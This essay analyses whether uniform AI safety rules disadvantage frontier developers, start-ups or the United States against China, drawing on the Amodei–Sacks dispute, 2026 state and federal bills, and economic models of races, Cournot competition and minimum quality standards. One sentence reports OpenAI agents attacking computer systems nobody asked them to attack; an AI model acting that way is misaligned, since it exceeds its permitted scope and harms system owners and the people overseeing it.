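# Competitiveness objections to AI safety regulation, and whether uniform rules change what firms compete on

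## What the dispute is about

AI safety regulation legally requires companies that build AI systems to look for dangers in those systems, reduce them, and show outsiders how they have done so. Opponents often raise the competitiveness objection, which is that these requirements make a company or country fall behind its rivals. The standard reply is that a uniform safety rule, meaning a legal safety requirement that applies in the same words to every firm in a defined group, burdens all of those firms alike, so none of them falls behind the others. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on which rivals the objection is about.

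On 30 November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an outline for federal legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main proposals: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied the same day that the plan was regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules for their own benefit. Sacks wrote that the duties amounted to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work at all for the many small custom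 models now spreading through businesses.

Anthropic could slow down without a law, and to some extent it has, recently delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But a company that waits alone falls behind those that don't, and an agreement with its rivals to wait together would raise problems under competition law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had already told the companies in September to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an approval regime or an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". In his view, product liability and market pressure already discipline them. A statute is the remaining way for Amodei to get every company to wait at once.

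Amodei and Sacks were mostly talking about different companies, so both could be right. Amodei worries about universal compliance because a few firms could overtake Anthropic while it waits, and Sacks worries about the burden of fixed costs on firms far smaller than those. In October, Sacks conceded that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

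### Three contests under one word

"Competitiveness" covers at least three contests, and a rule can leave one of them untouched while it tilts another.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for customers and staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products to the same customers and recruit from the same small pool of researchers. Their leaders largely agree on regulation in principle. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, the chiefs of all three companies published plans for it. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares these plans. All three called for independent outsiders to test models before release and for a single US-led body to set standards, and all three covered only the most powerful models. One would expect such support both from firms that think an equal burden won't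 change their ranking and from firms that hope to gain on everybody else, so the support alone doesn't show which view these companies hold.

Frontier developers also compete with smaller firms and would-be entrants. Some of these train their own models, while others adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nearly everyone in the debate professes concern for these smaller companies. Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare young companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare noted in a review of his proposals. But a small firm can still build something dangerous. VandeHei and Allen contrast Sacks's complaint with safety advocates' long-standing worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

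The remaining contest is between countries, which in American debate nearly always means the United States and China. The Trump administration has built its AI policy around this contest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consistent effort since early 2025 to remove regulation that the administration considers burdensome, so that the United States wins a global race. The companies share the aim. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because, as he put it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he answers the worry that a slower pace would hand China the lead by arguing that the United States has other means of holding China back and enough of an advantage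 to take reasonable precautions. This contest differs in kind from the commercial ones because a government may care about military or intelligence uses of AI that never appear in any company's sales.

### Absolute cost and relative disadvantage

Sorting out these claims depends mostly on two distinctions. The first is between an absolute cost, which is whatever a firm pays to obey a rule, and a relative disadvantage, which is a loss of position against rivals that arises only when the rivals pay less. The second is between a fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with the firm's sales or output, and a variable cost, which does. An annual audit is a roughly fixed cost, while monitoring every answer a model gives is a variable one, since twice as many answers need about twice as much monitoring.

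A firm that sells q units, pays a fixed compliance cost F and pays a further v on each unit bears a cost per unit of

F/q + v.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law requires an audit costing $10 million a year and monitoring that costs 2 cents per dollar of sales. An American frontier developer with sales of $20 billion pays 2.05 cents on the dollar, and an American rival with sales of $30 billion pays about 2.03 cents. No customer will switch over a difference that small, so the rule is effectively neutral between them. A start-up with sales of $20 million pays 52 cents on the dollar, 50 of them for the audit, and probably closes. A foreign company that sells only where the law does not apply pays nothing, which gives it an edge of about 2 cents per dollar of sales over the two American developers.

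The arithmetic also explains why the remedies differ. Between two firms under the same law, the variable cost v cancels out and the gap comes entirely from F, so exempting small firms from the audit removes nearly all of the start-up's handicap. Against a foreign rival, neither cost cancels out, and almost the whole gap comes from v, which the exemption does not reduce.

In this example every firm pays the same price for an audit and for monitoring, but real firms will pay different amounts. A firm that already tests its models thoroughly, and can prove to an auditor that they are safe, will comply sooner and at lower cost than one that starts from nothing. A uniform rule can therefore help some firms and hurt others, even among firms of equal size. Supporters of regulation see this as a merit because it gives firms a reason to get better at safety.

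Absolute costs still matter. If every developer pays 2 cents more, prices rise, customers buy less AI, and some useful work doesn't get done. Legislators can reasonably weigh that loss against the harm a rule prevents. But an estimate that a law would cost the industry a billion dollars doesn't show which firms would lose business to which competitors.

### Money, staff time and delay

Compliance takes staff time as well as money, and staff time is harder to come by. A firm that is short of money can borrow it or raise it from investors, though on worse terms if the firm is small. But the engineers who can test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities are often people who would otherwise be improving it, and a company cannot quickly hire more of them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes a version of this argument in *The US is advancing AI safety through state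 and federal action*, saying that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources, especially at start-ups and small companies, away from work that would do more for safety. OpenAI has an obvious interest in facing one set of rules, but the mechanism is plausible because each new set of forms and definitions adds a fixed cost.

Delay is different again, because no firm can recover the lost time by spending money. Under the longest version of Amodei's proposed wait, 90 days, a developer that finishes a new model 60 days before its nearest domestic rival keeps its lead, because both have to wait. The leader starts using its model to build the next one on day 90, and the rival does so on day 150. But if the rival is in a country without the rule, it can start on day 60, which puts it 30 days ahead of the former leader. If the next round goes the same way, it gains another 90 days.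 A start-up faces a different problem. If its investors have given it enough money to last a year, a 90-day wait before it can sell anything uses up a quarter of that.

The dispute over rules that slow AI development is sharper than the dispute over paperwork because a frontier developer can replace lost revenue fairly easily, but a lost lead much less easily. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

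### Laws and bills in December 2026

No federal statute yet imposes safety duties on frontier developers as a group, but three states and the European Union have acted. Three bills stand out in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. In the table, "operations" means the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | What it requires |
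|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports; developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
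| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Frontier developers | Much the same, plus a compulsory independent audit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Companies that supply such models in the EU, wherever they are based; stricter duties for models that pose a "systemic risk" | Documentation for all; risk assessment, mitigation, security and incident reports for the stricter class |
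| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Pending, revised in November 2026 | Developers of advanced models | Evaluation through independent verification bodies; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Pending | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release; independent verification |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability for unintended actions by models, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

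The US state laws are modest. CSIS found that the heavier proposals failed and that those mirroring existing industry practice passed. California and New York each included a mandatory outside audit in some version of their bills but removed it before the final version. A law that copies what the leading companies already do adds little to their costs, while a newcomer that grows large enough to be covered has to set up all the required practices from scratch. CSIS judged that the European rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law, and regulators can designate smaller models that they consider dangerous.

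All three federal bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would slow a company down. The MONITOR Act would delay releases by requiring approval first. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost at once. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor that states may exceed, whereas Lehane wants the states to pass matching laws. If states do go further, a company may face several rules at once, each applying equally to all the firms it covers and each adding a fixed cost.

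It is uncertain whether the federal bills will pass. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators' other proposals included a "kill switch" requirement and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress sits in January will have to be reintroduced. California may move sooner. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom called for state power to cap AI-driven AI development and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work on it with the legislature from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

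Meanwhile, the federal executive is acting by other means. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In June the government issued an export-control directive that temporarily cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. An order against one company's products is very far from a uniform rule, and it puts that company at a relative disadvantage, whether or not that is the intent. Comparisons of regulation with its absence therefore need to account for the government intervening in companies' business even without a statute.

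### Four positions

Supporters of uniform safety rules argue that binding every frontier developer puts none of them at a disadvantage and may lead them to compete on safety. Critics such as Sacks argue that equal rules favor the largest firms, which can spread fixed compliance costs over far more sales. Those who worry chiefly about China argue that a national rule, even if it treats domestic firms equally, helps the foreign rivals it does not bind. Others say AI companies already compete on safety for staff, customers and reputation, so a law would add cost and delay for little gain. This last view draws heavily on Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which firms copy a rival's safer practices, although Amodei himself says the race to the bottom is "very real" and wants the law as well.

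## The case that equal rules put no firm at a disadvantage

Supporters of uniform safety rules argue that, without them, competition pushes careful companies to lower their standards. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the act, describes two companies that are each about to release a model. Company A spends six months on safety testing. Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers, so A tests its next model for only three months, and later ones for two months and then one. Neither company wants to sell something dangerous, but each loses business by taking more care than its rival. Bores concludes that the state should set minimum standards for all the leading developers, so that none is under pressure to cut corners.

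Bores offers New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state imposed security requirements on financial institutions in 2017 and, through the SHIELD Act of 2019, on any business that handles New Yorkers' data. Companies must run a security program and report breaches, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. Bores observes that Wall Street did not move to Delaware. That is decent evidence that the requirements were bearable, although a bank with customers in New York could not have escaped the SHIELD Act by moving. It is weaker evidence that the rules put no firm at a disadvantage, because they could have shifted business from some banks to others even if every bank stayed, and Bores gives no figures on market shares.

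His bill, the RAISE Act, also doesn't match his story, because it applies the same rules to both companies without requiring the same amount of care. As he describes it, the act covers companies that spend over $100 million on training the most capable models. It requires them to publish safety plans, report incidents and hold back any model that their own tests show to be unreasonably dangerous, but it sets no minimum testing period. Company B could publish a plan for three months of testing, follow it and still launch first.

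Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, extends the argument from testing to the speed of development. Writing in September, he was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that developers can get this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI" if they slow down together. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian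 ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but made no such commitment on pace.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Lawfare reported that Anthropic has also said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On the milder matter of disclosure, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 and warned that, without it, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. The company welcomed "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", and a California State Senate press release on the bill used the same metaphor.

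### Why firms that prefer caution may still cut corners

Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs. Each cell gives firm A's payoff and then firm B's, counting everything the firms care about, including safety.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
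|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A is careless** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

A does better by being careless, whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 8 rather than 6, and if B is careless, A gets 4 rather than 2. B faces the same choice, so both firms are careless and get 4 each, though they would get 6 each if both were careful. Promises don't help much, because each firm gains 2 by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

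Suppose that a law fines careless firms 3. A careless firm then gets 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, while a careful firm still gets 6 and 2. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither firm has to trust the other or guess its plans. Both get 6, and neither falls behind the other. Any fine above 2 is enough if the regulator catches every offender, but if it catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 4. The argument therefore depends heavily on verification, which is why Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step in checking any commitment on pace.

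Compliance also costs money. If audits and paperwork cost each careful firm 1, both still end up with 5 rather than the 4 they would get if both were careless, although the fine must now exceed 3. If compliance costs each firm more than 2, both would be better off careless, and supporters would have to justify the rule by the harm it prevents to other people.

The table may not describe AI companies well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such efforts were voluntary. Firms stuck in the bottom right cell would not have done so. Firms already have some reason to take care, whether reputation, recruitment or conviction, and the gain from carelessness may be smaller than the table assumes.

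The assumption of equal payoffs is harder to defend. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. It has had two profitable quarters in a row, is preparing to sell shares to the public and is outcompeting OpenAI. Suppose mutual caution is worth 9 to the leader and 3 to a challenger, because it preserves their ranking, while a careless race is worth 4 to each. Caution gives the two firms more in total, 12 against 8, but a rule that binds both equally leaves the challenger worse off by 1, even if the leader proposed it in good faith.

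*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first transformative AI and choose how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, where a high µ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety where that figure exceeds 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%, and with five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between the two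 teams removes the risk. If the two hostile teams instead know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises to about 67%, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. They suggest that better relations might allow the teams to agree on more safety than they would choose alone.

A uniform safety rule could replace that agreement. If a regulator held every team to full safety, each team's score would fall to its capability minus 1, the most capable team would still win, and the risk would disappear. The rule favors no team because the model assumes that a given amount of safety lowers every team's score by the same number of points. But when teams know their own capabilities, the weakest ones take the fewest precautions, so they would have to change their behavior the most.

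### Equal costs in a two-firm market

The same question can be put in terms of sales and profits. Take two firms that each decide how much to supply, after which prices settle at the level that sells everything. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition after the economist who first analyzed it, and it suits industries in which firms commit to capacity in advance, as AI developers do with data centers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a standard model of this kind. With two firms, the first one's output is

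q1 = (2 − g − 2c1 + g·c2) / ((2 − g)(2 + g)),

and its profit is q1 squared. Here c1 and c2 are the firms' costs per unit, on a scale where 1 is the most that anyone would pay for a unit, and g measures how alike the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A firm sells less when its own costs rise and more when its rival's do.

The table uses g = 0.5 and a hypothetical safety rule that adds an average of 0.05 per unit to the costs of the firms it covers.

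| Case | Unit costs (firms 1, 2) | Outputs | Profits | Firm 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal firms, no rule | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.320, 0.320 | 0.102, 0.102 | 50% |
| Equal firms, both pay 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.300, 0.300 | 0.090, 0.090 | 50% |
| Equal firms, only firm 2 pays | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.327, 0.293 | 0.107, 0.086 | 47.3% |
| Unequal firms, no rule | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.333, 0.267 | 0.111, 0.071 | 44.4% |
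| Unequal firms, both pay 0.05 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.313, 0.247 | 0.098, 0.061 | 44.0% |
| Equal firms, firm 1 pays 0.01 and firm 2 pays 0.09 | 0.21, 0.29 | 0.327, 0.273 | 0.107, 0.075 | 45.6% |

When two equal firms both pay for safety precautions, each keeps half of the market. The price rises from 0.52 to 0.55, so customers bear 0.03 of the extra cost and the firms absorb 0.02. Each firm's profit falls by about 12%, and the firms may well complain about that, but neither is at a disadvantage to the other. If only one firm takes the precautions, its share drops to about 47% and its profit falls by 16%, while its rival's profit rises by 4%. A firm that wants to take the precautions anyway would therefore prefer a law that requires them of both firms.

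If the firms start with unequal costs, an equal charge is not strictly neutral. Both firms lose the same 0.020 units of output, but this is a larger fraction of the weaker firm's sales, so its share falls from 44.4% to 44.0% and its profit falls by 14%, compared with 12% for the stronger firm. The effect is too small to be much of an argument against regulation, and making the products more alike barely changes it. With g at 0.9, the weaker firm's share falls from 41.2% to 40.6%.

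Whether the charge is equal matters much more. In the last row of the table, firm 1 has greater safety capability, meaning it is better at making its products safe and proving that they are, so it pays far less to obey the same law. Firm 2 loses 27% of its profit. Firm 1 earns 4% more than without the rule, even though its own costs rise, because its rival's costs rise by much more. When g is 0.5, firm 1 gains whenever its rival's cost increase is more than four times its own. Frontier developers could gain in this way from a law such as SB 53, which largely copies what they already do, if it costs other developers much more.

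An equal rule is neutral only when it imposes equal costs on similar firms. The formula also leaves out fixed compliance costs, which burden small firms most.

### How a safety floor changes the gap between firms

In the two-firm example, safety is purely a cost, and customers would pay nothing for it. Economists who study minimum quality standards usually assume that buyers value quality, and ask what happens when a government bans the worst products. A safety floor, the minimum level of safety that a rule requires, is one such standard.

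Leland (1979), in *Quacks, lemons and licensing*, studied markets in which buyers know less about quality than sellers do. If buyers can't tell good work from bad, they pay the same for both, so good sellers leave or stop trying and quality falls. Leland found that a minimum quality standard improves matters in a number of such markets. The standard is unlikely to affect all sellers equally. Banning the worst products raises what buyers expect and will pay, which benefits sellers who already met the standard, while the others have to improve or leave. Leland also warned that an industry left to set its own standard would probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that quality generally tends to fall in these markets but concluded that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. If suppliers' costs differ from the pattern Leland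 assumed, the market need not supply too little quality.

According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification, which informs buyers without banning anything, would probably work better than a compulsory minimum standard. Certification looks weaker for the worst dangers of AI. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the company whose model helped cause it, and a customer who knew of the danger might buy the model anyway.

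Later economists assumed that buyers could see quality and studied how two firms position themselves. Typically, one sells a better product at a high price and the other sells a basic product at a low price. They choose different quality levels because, with identical products, they would undercut each other until neither made a profit. A minimum quality standard set between the two levels forces the lower-quality firm to improve its product. The higher-quality firm already complies, but it also improves its product to set it apart from its rival's again. Because each further improvement costs more than the last, it restores only part of the original gap.

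Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed this for firms that compete on price and whose fixed costs rise with quality, as they would if quality came from research. As Garella (2003) summarizes in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, the weaker firm's profit rises and the better firm's falls, provided that the floor is not too high. The weaker firm gains from being required to improve because its rival would have had little reason to believe a voluntary promise. Once the rival had moved further upmarket, the weaker firm would have wanted to save its money. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, describe the floor as a valuable commitment for the weaker firm.

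*Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) kept price competition but let quality raise variable costs, as monitoring does. A mild quality floor again raised both firms' quality and cut the better firm's profit. *International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Petropoulou, 2008) uses the same type of model, and without regulation its two firms choose quality levels of about 0.41 and 0.20. If a floor of 0.22 is put into Petropoulou's profit formulas, the better firm moves up to about 0.42, which restores roughly half of the quality lead it lost when the weaker firm improved. The better firm's profit falls by 11% and the weaker firm's rises by 3%. Napel and Oldehaver add a condition to the Crampes and Hollander result. If the better firm's unit costs do not rise steeply enough with quality compared with its rival's, a floor can widen the quality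 gap and leave firms and buyers worse off overall.

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, went back to fixed costs but had the firms compete on quantity. With that change, both firms lose. Napel and Oldehaver reproduce his result with explicit formulas that show the size of the effects. If the floor is one third above the level the weaker firm would have chosen, the better firm raises its quality by only half a percent. Its profit falls by 21%, and the weaker firm's falls by 10%. If the floor is slightly more than twice that level, the weaker firm makes no profit, and any higher floor would drive it out and leave its rival with a monopoly.

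These results differ because the better firm's move upmarket affects the weaker firm differently in each model. Under price competition, the move helps the weaker firm, because firms undercut each other less when their products are further apart in quality. Under quantity competition, firms undercut each other less to begin with, so the weaker firm gains little from the wider gap and loses customers to the better product. AI developers could fit either model. When computing capacity is scarce, each can sell about as much as it can run, which resembles Valletti's model, but when capacity is plentiful they are more likely to cut prices.

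In Garella's own model, a quality floor can lower average quality in the market. Garella assumes that customers also have favorite brands and that one firm can improve quality more cheaply than the other. If the floor is set between the two firms' quality levels, the weaker firm improves and the better firm is left with fewer customers. Because the return on improving quality is proportional to the number of customers, the better firm then lowers its quality. This would be a serious drawback for AI if the safer developer also had the most capable model, since any loosening would occur where the potential for harm is greatest.

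| Model | Firms compete on | Quality raises | Better firm | Weaker firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnen | Price | Fixed costs | Loses | Gains if the floor is mild |
| Crampes and Hollander | Price | Unit costs | Loses | Gains if the floor is mild |
| Valletti | Quantity | Fixed costs | Loses | Loses |
| Garella | Price, with brand loyalty | Fixed costs | Loses and lowers its quality | Can gain if the floor is mild |

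The better firm loses in all four models, whereas the firm with more safety capability came out ahead in the last row of the two-firm example. The two results rest on different assumptions about customers. If customers pay extra for safety, a floor takes away part of the safer firm's selling point; otherwise, it mainly raises the rival's costs. Most customers probably choose an AI model for what it can do and treat its safety as secondary. Kuhn (2007), in *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly*, showed that when buyers care more about a product's basic usefulness than about its quality, the lower-quality firm can come to dominate, first in market share and then in profit. A safer developer in that position has more to gain from a floor than Ronnen's model suggests.

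Valletti also found that even a mild floor lowers total welfare, but he counted only the firms and their buyers. Ronnen noted that the case for floors is stronger when one person's purchase protects others, as with safety products. Harm to outsiders is the main reason to regulate frontier AI, so Valletti's welfare result does not apply there, although his finding that both firms lose still might.

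Competition's effect on safety also depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Tsoy modeled a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots, which bear the cost when the model gives toxic or unqualified advice. Competition generally led these businesses to invest more in safety than would have maximized their joint profits, the reverse of Bores's race to the bottom. The developer might still invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit. A legal minimum raised investment in safety, though a strict one cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy limits these conclusions to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. A travel agency loses business when its chatbot misleads a customer, but a developer has no comparable incentive to spend money preventing an unlikely disaster that would mostly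 harm strangers. The collective-action argument is therefore most convincing for catastrophic risks, which the RAISE Act and SB 53 address. Customers are also unlikely to pay much to avoid those risks, so the safer developer would lose few sales if a legal minimum made its rivals safer too. The minimum's effect on how developers rank against one another would depend mostly on how much each had to spend to meet it.

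## The case that equal rules favor the largest firms

Critics of AI regulation use "regulatory capture" for several different complaints. A rule may unintentionally burden small firms most. Regulated firms may have helped write the rule. Or a large firm may support a costly rule because it will cost its rivals even more. These complaints need different evidence, and only the burden on small firms follows from arithmetic alone.

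### A fixed cost on a small budget

Suppose a safety law requires audits, staff and reports that cost every developer $25 million a year. That is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $25 billion a year, and 5% of the budget of one that spends $500 million. If each company's profit before the law was a tenth of its budget, the larger one loses 1% of its profit and the smaller one loses half. The smaller company can't easily pass the cost on to customers, because it would have to raise its prices by about 4.5%, while its larger rival would have to raise them by only about 0.1%.

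The cost also makes it harder to start a company. A new developer will need an extra $25 million a year before it earns anything, and some investors will put their money elsewhere.

In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) warned a House subcommittee of "high compliance costs that only the largest players can afford", but gave no estimate of them. Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. His main example was the more than 900 AI bills then before state legislatures, whose requirements sometimes conflicted, and he wanted Congress to override the restrictive ones. Conflicting state requirements are a good argument against fifty different rules but a weaker one against a single uniform rule.

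The $25 million figure is invented, and the real cost of the present state laws may be far lower. New York recently cut the maximum fines in its RAISE Act by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If obeying the law cost $25 million a year, a company that cared only about money might rather risk the fines. So either compliance is fairly cheap or the law relies heavily on companies' concern for their reputations. Heavier duties, such as having evaluators work inside each company, would cost more. Researchers have measured how such burdens fall on different firms in older fields such as privacy law and drug approval.

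### Capture and rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments can do things for an industry that it cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $10 a year each and five firms split the money equally. Each firm gains $200 million a year and will spend heavily on lobbying for the rule, while few customers will notice it. Politicians need votes and campaign money, and the industry can supply both. Stigler concluded that regulation generally serves mainly the industry it governs. One of his tests used state truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when American railroads wanted to hold trucking back. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones.

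Stigler's theory, which Chilson relies on, fits AI only in part. The losers in Stigler's account are scattered and silent, whereas the opponents of AI rules include rich investors and an adviser to the president. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires new firms to get a license. Legislators also weakened both laws by dropping mandatory outside audits and, in New York, cutting the fines. An industry might well lobby for a weak law to head off a strong one, which would also be capture, but a weak law does little to keep competitors out. The MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, would be much more useful to a company that wanted to keep them out.

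*Raising Rivals' Costs*, by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), explains how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. In the basic case, one large firm faces many small competitors. When the competitors' costs per unit rise, they supply less at any given price, and the market price goes up. If the price rises by more than the large firm's own cost per unit does, the large firm makes more profit. Raising competitors' costs is safer for the large firm than selling at a loss to drive them out, because it loses nothing up front and doesn't need them to go bankrupt. Similarly, in the two-firm market described earlier, the firm that could comply cheaply earned 4% more with the rule than without it.

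Fixed costs help large firms more slowly. A start-up that has paid for its audit still wants every customer it can get, so it has no immediate reason to raise its price. The large firm gains only if the start-up closes or never opens. Suppose a large developer also pays the $25 million and keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales. It needs $125 million in new sales to break even. If the rule closes small rivals with combined sales of $1 billion, the developer has to win an eighth of their business, which is plausible. If their combined sales are only $100 million, it loses money even if it wins every customer. A frontier developer therefore has little to gain from driving out start-ups at their current size. It could gain a lot by stopping one that would have grown into a serious rival, but nobody can observe how large that start-up would have become.

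### Who makes the charge

Sacks has focused on the threshold at which a rule applies. In October he attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. He wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St. He repeated the complaint on 30 November, saying the threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks also questions his opponents' motives. He suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

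Anthropic does not deny writing the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill and that it had shared the text with a few congressional offices. Some criticism came from the other direction. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he would reject.

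Aidan Gomez is chief executive of Cohere, which builds AI systems for banks, telecommunications networks and defense ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, he calls the largest developers "a cartel by any other name". He accepts that "AI needs guardrails", and the dispute is over who writes them. His best precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its own rules, so it recognized three rating firms. It never published criteria by which a fourth could qualify, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, and the rating firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

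The precedent is most relevant to proposals for independent auditors of AI. If a regulator approves a few auditing firms and gives no reasons, those firms become a bottleneck, and developers that already work with them have an advantage. Publishing the criteria for new auditors would deal with much of the problem. Gomez's other example is an exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service. He worries that AI companies could get a similar exemption so that they can agree on a slower pace. A statute that set the pace directly would make such an exemption unnecessary, though the companies might still help write the statute.

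The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz speak for start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen warned of a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" that regulation would protect from start-ups and open-source competitors. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that bans on Sunday liquor sales benefited both Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers in such alliances usually get what they want.

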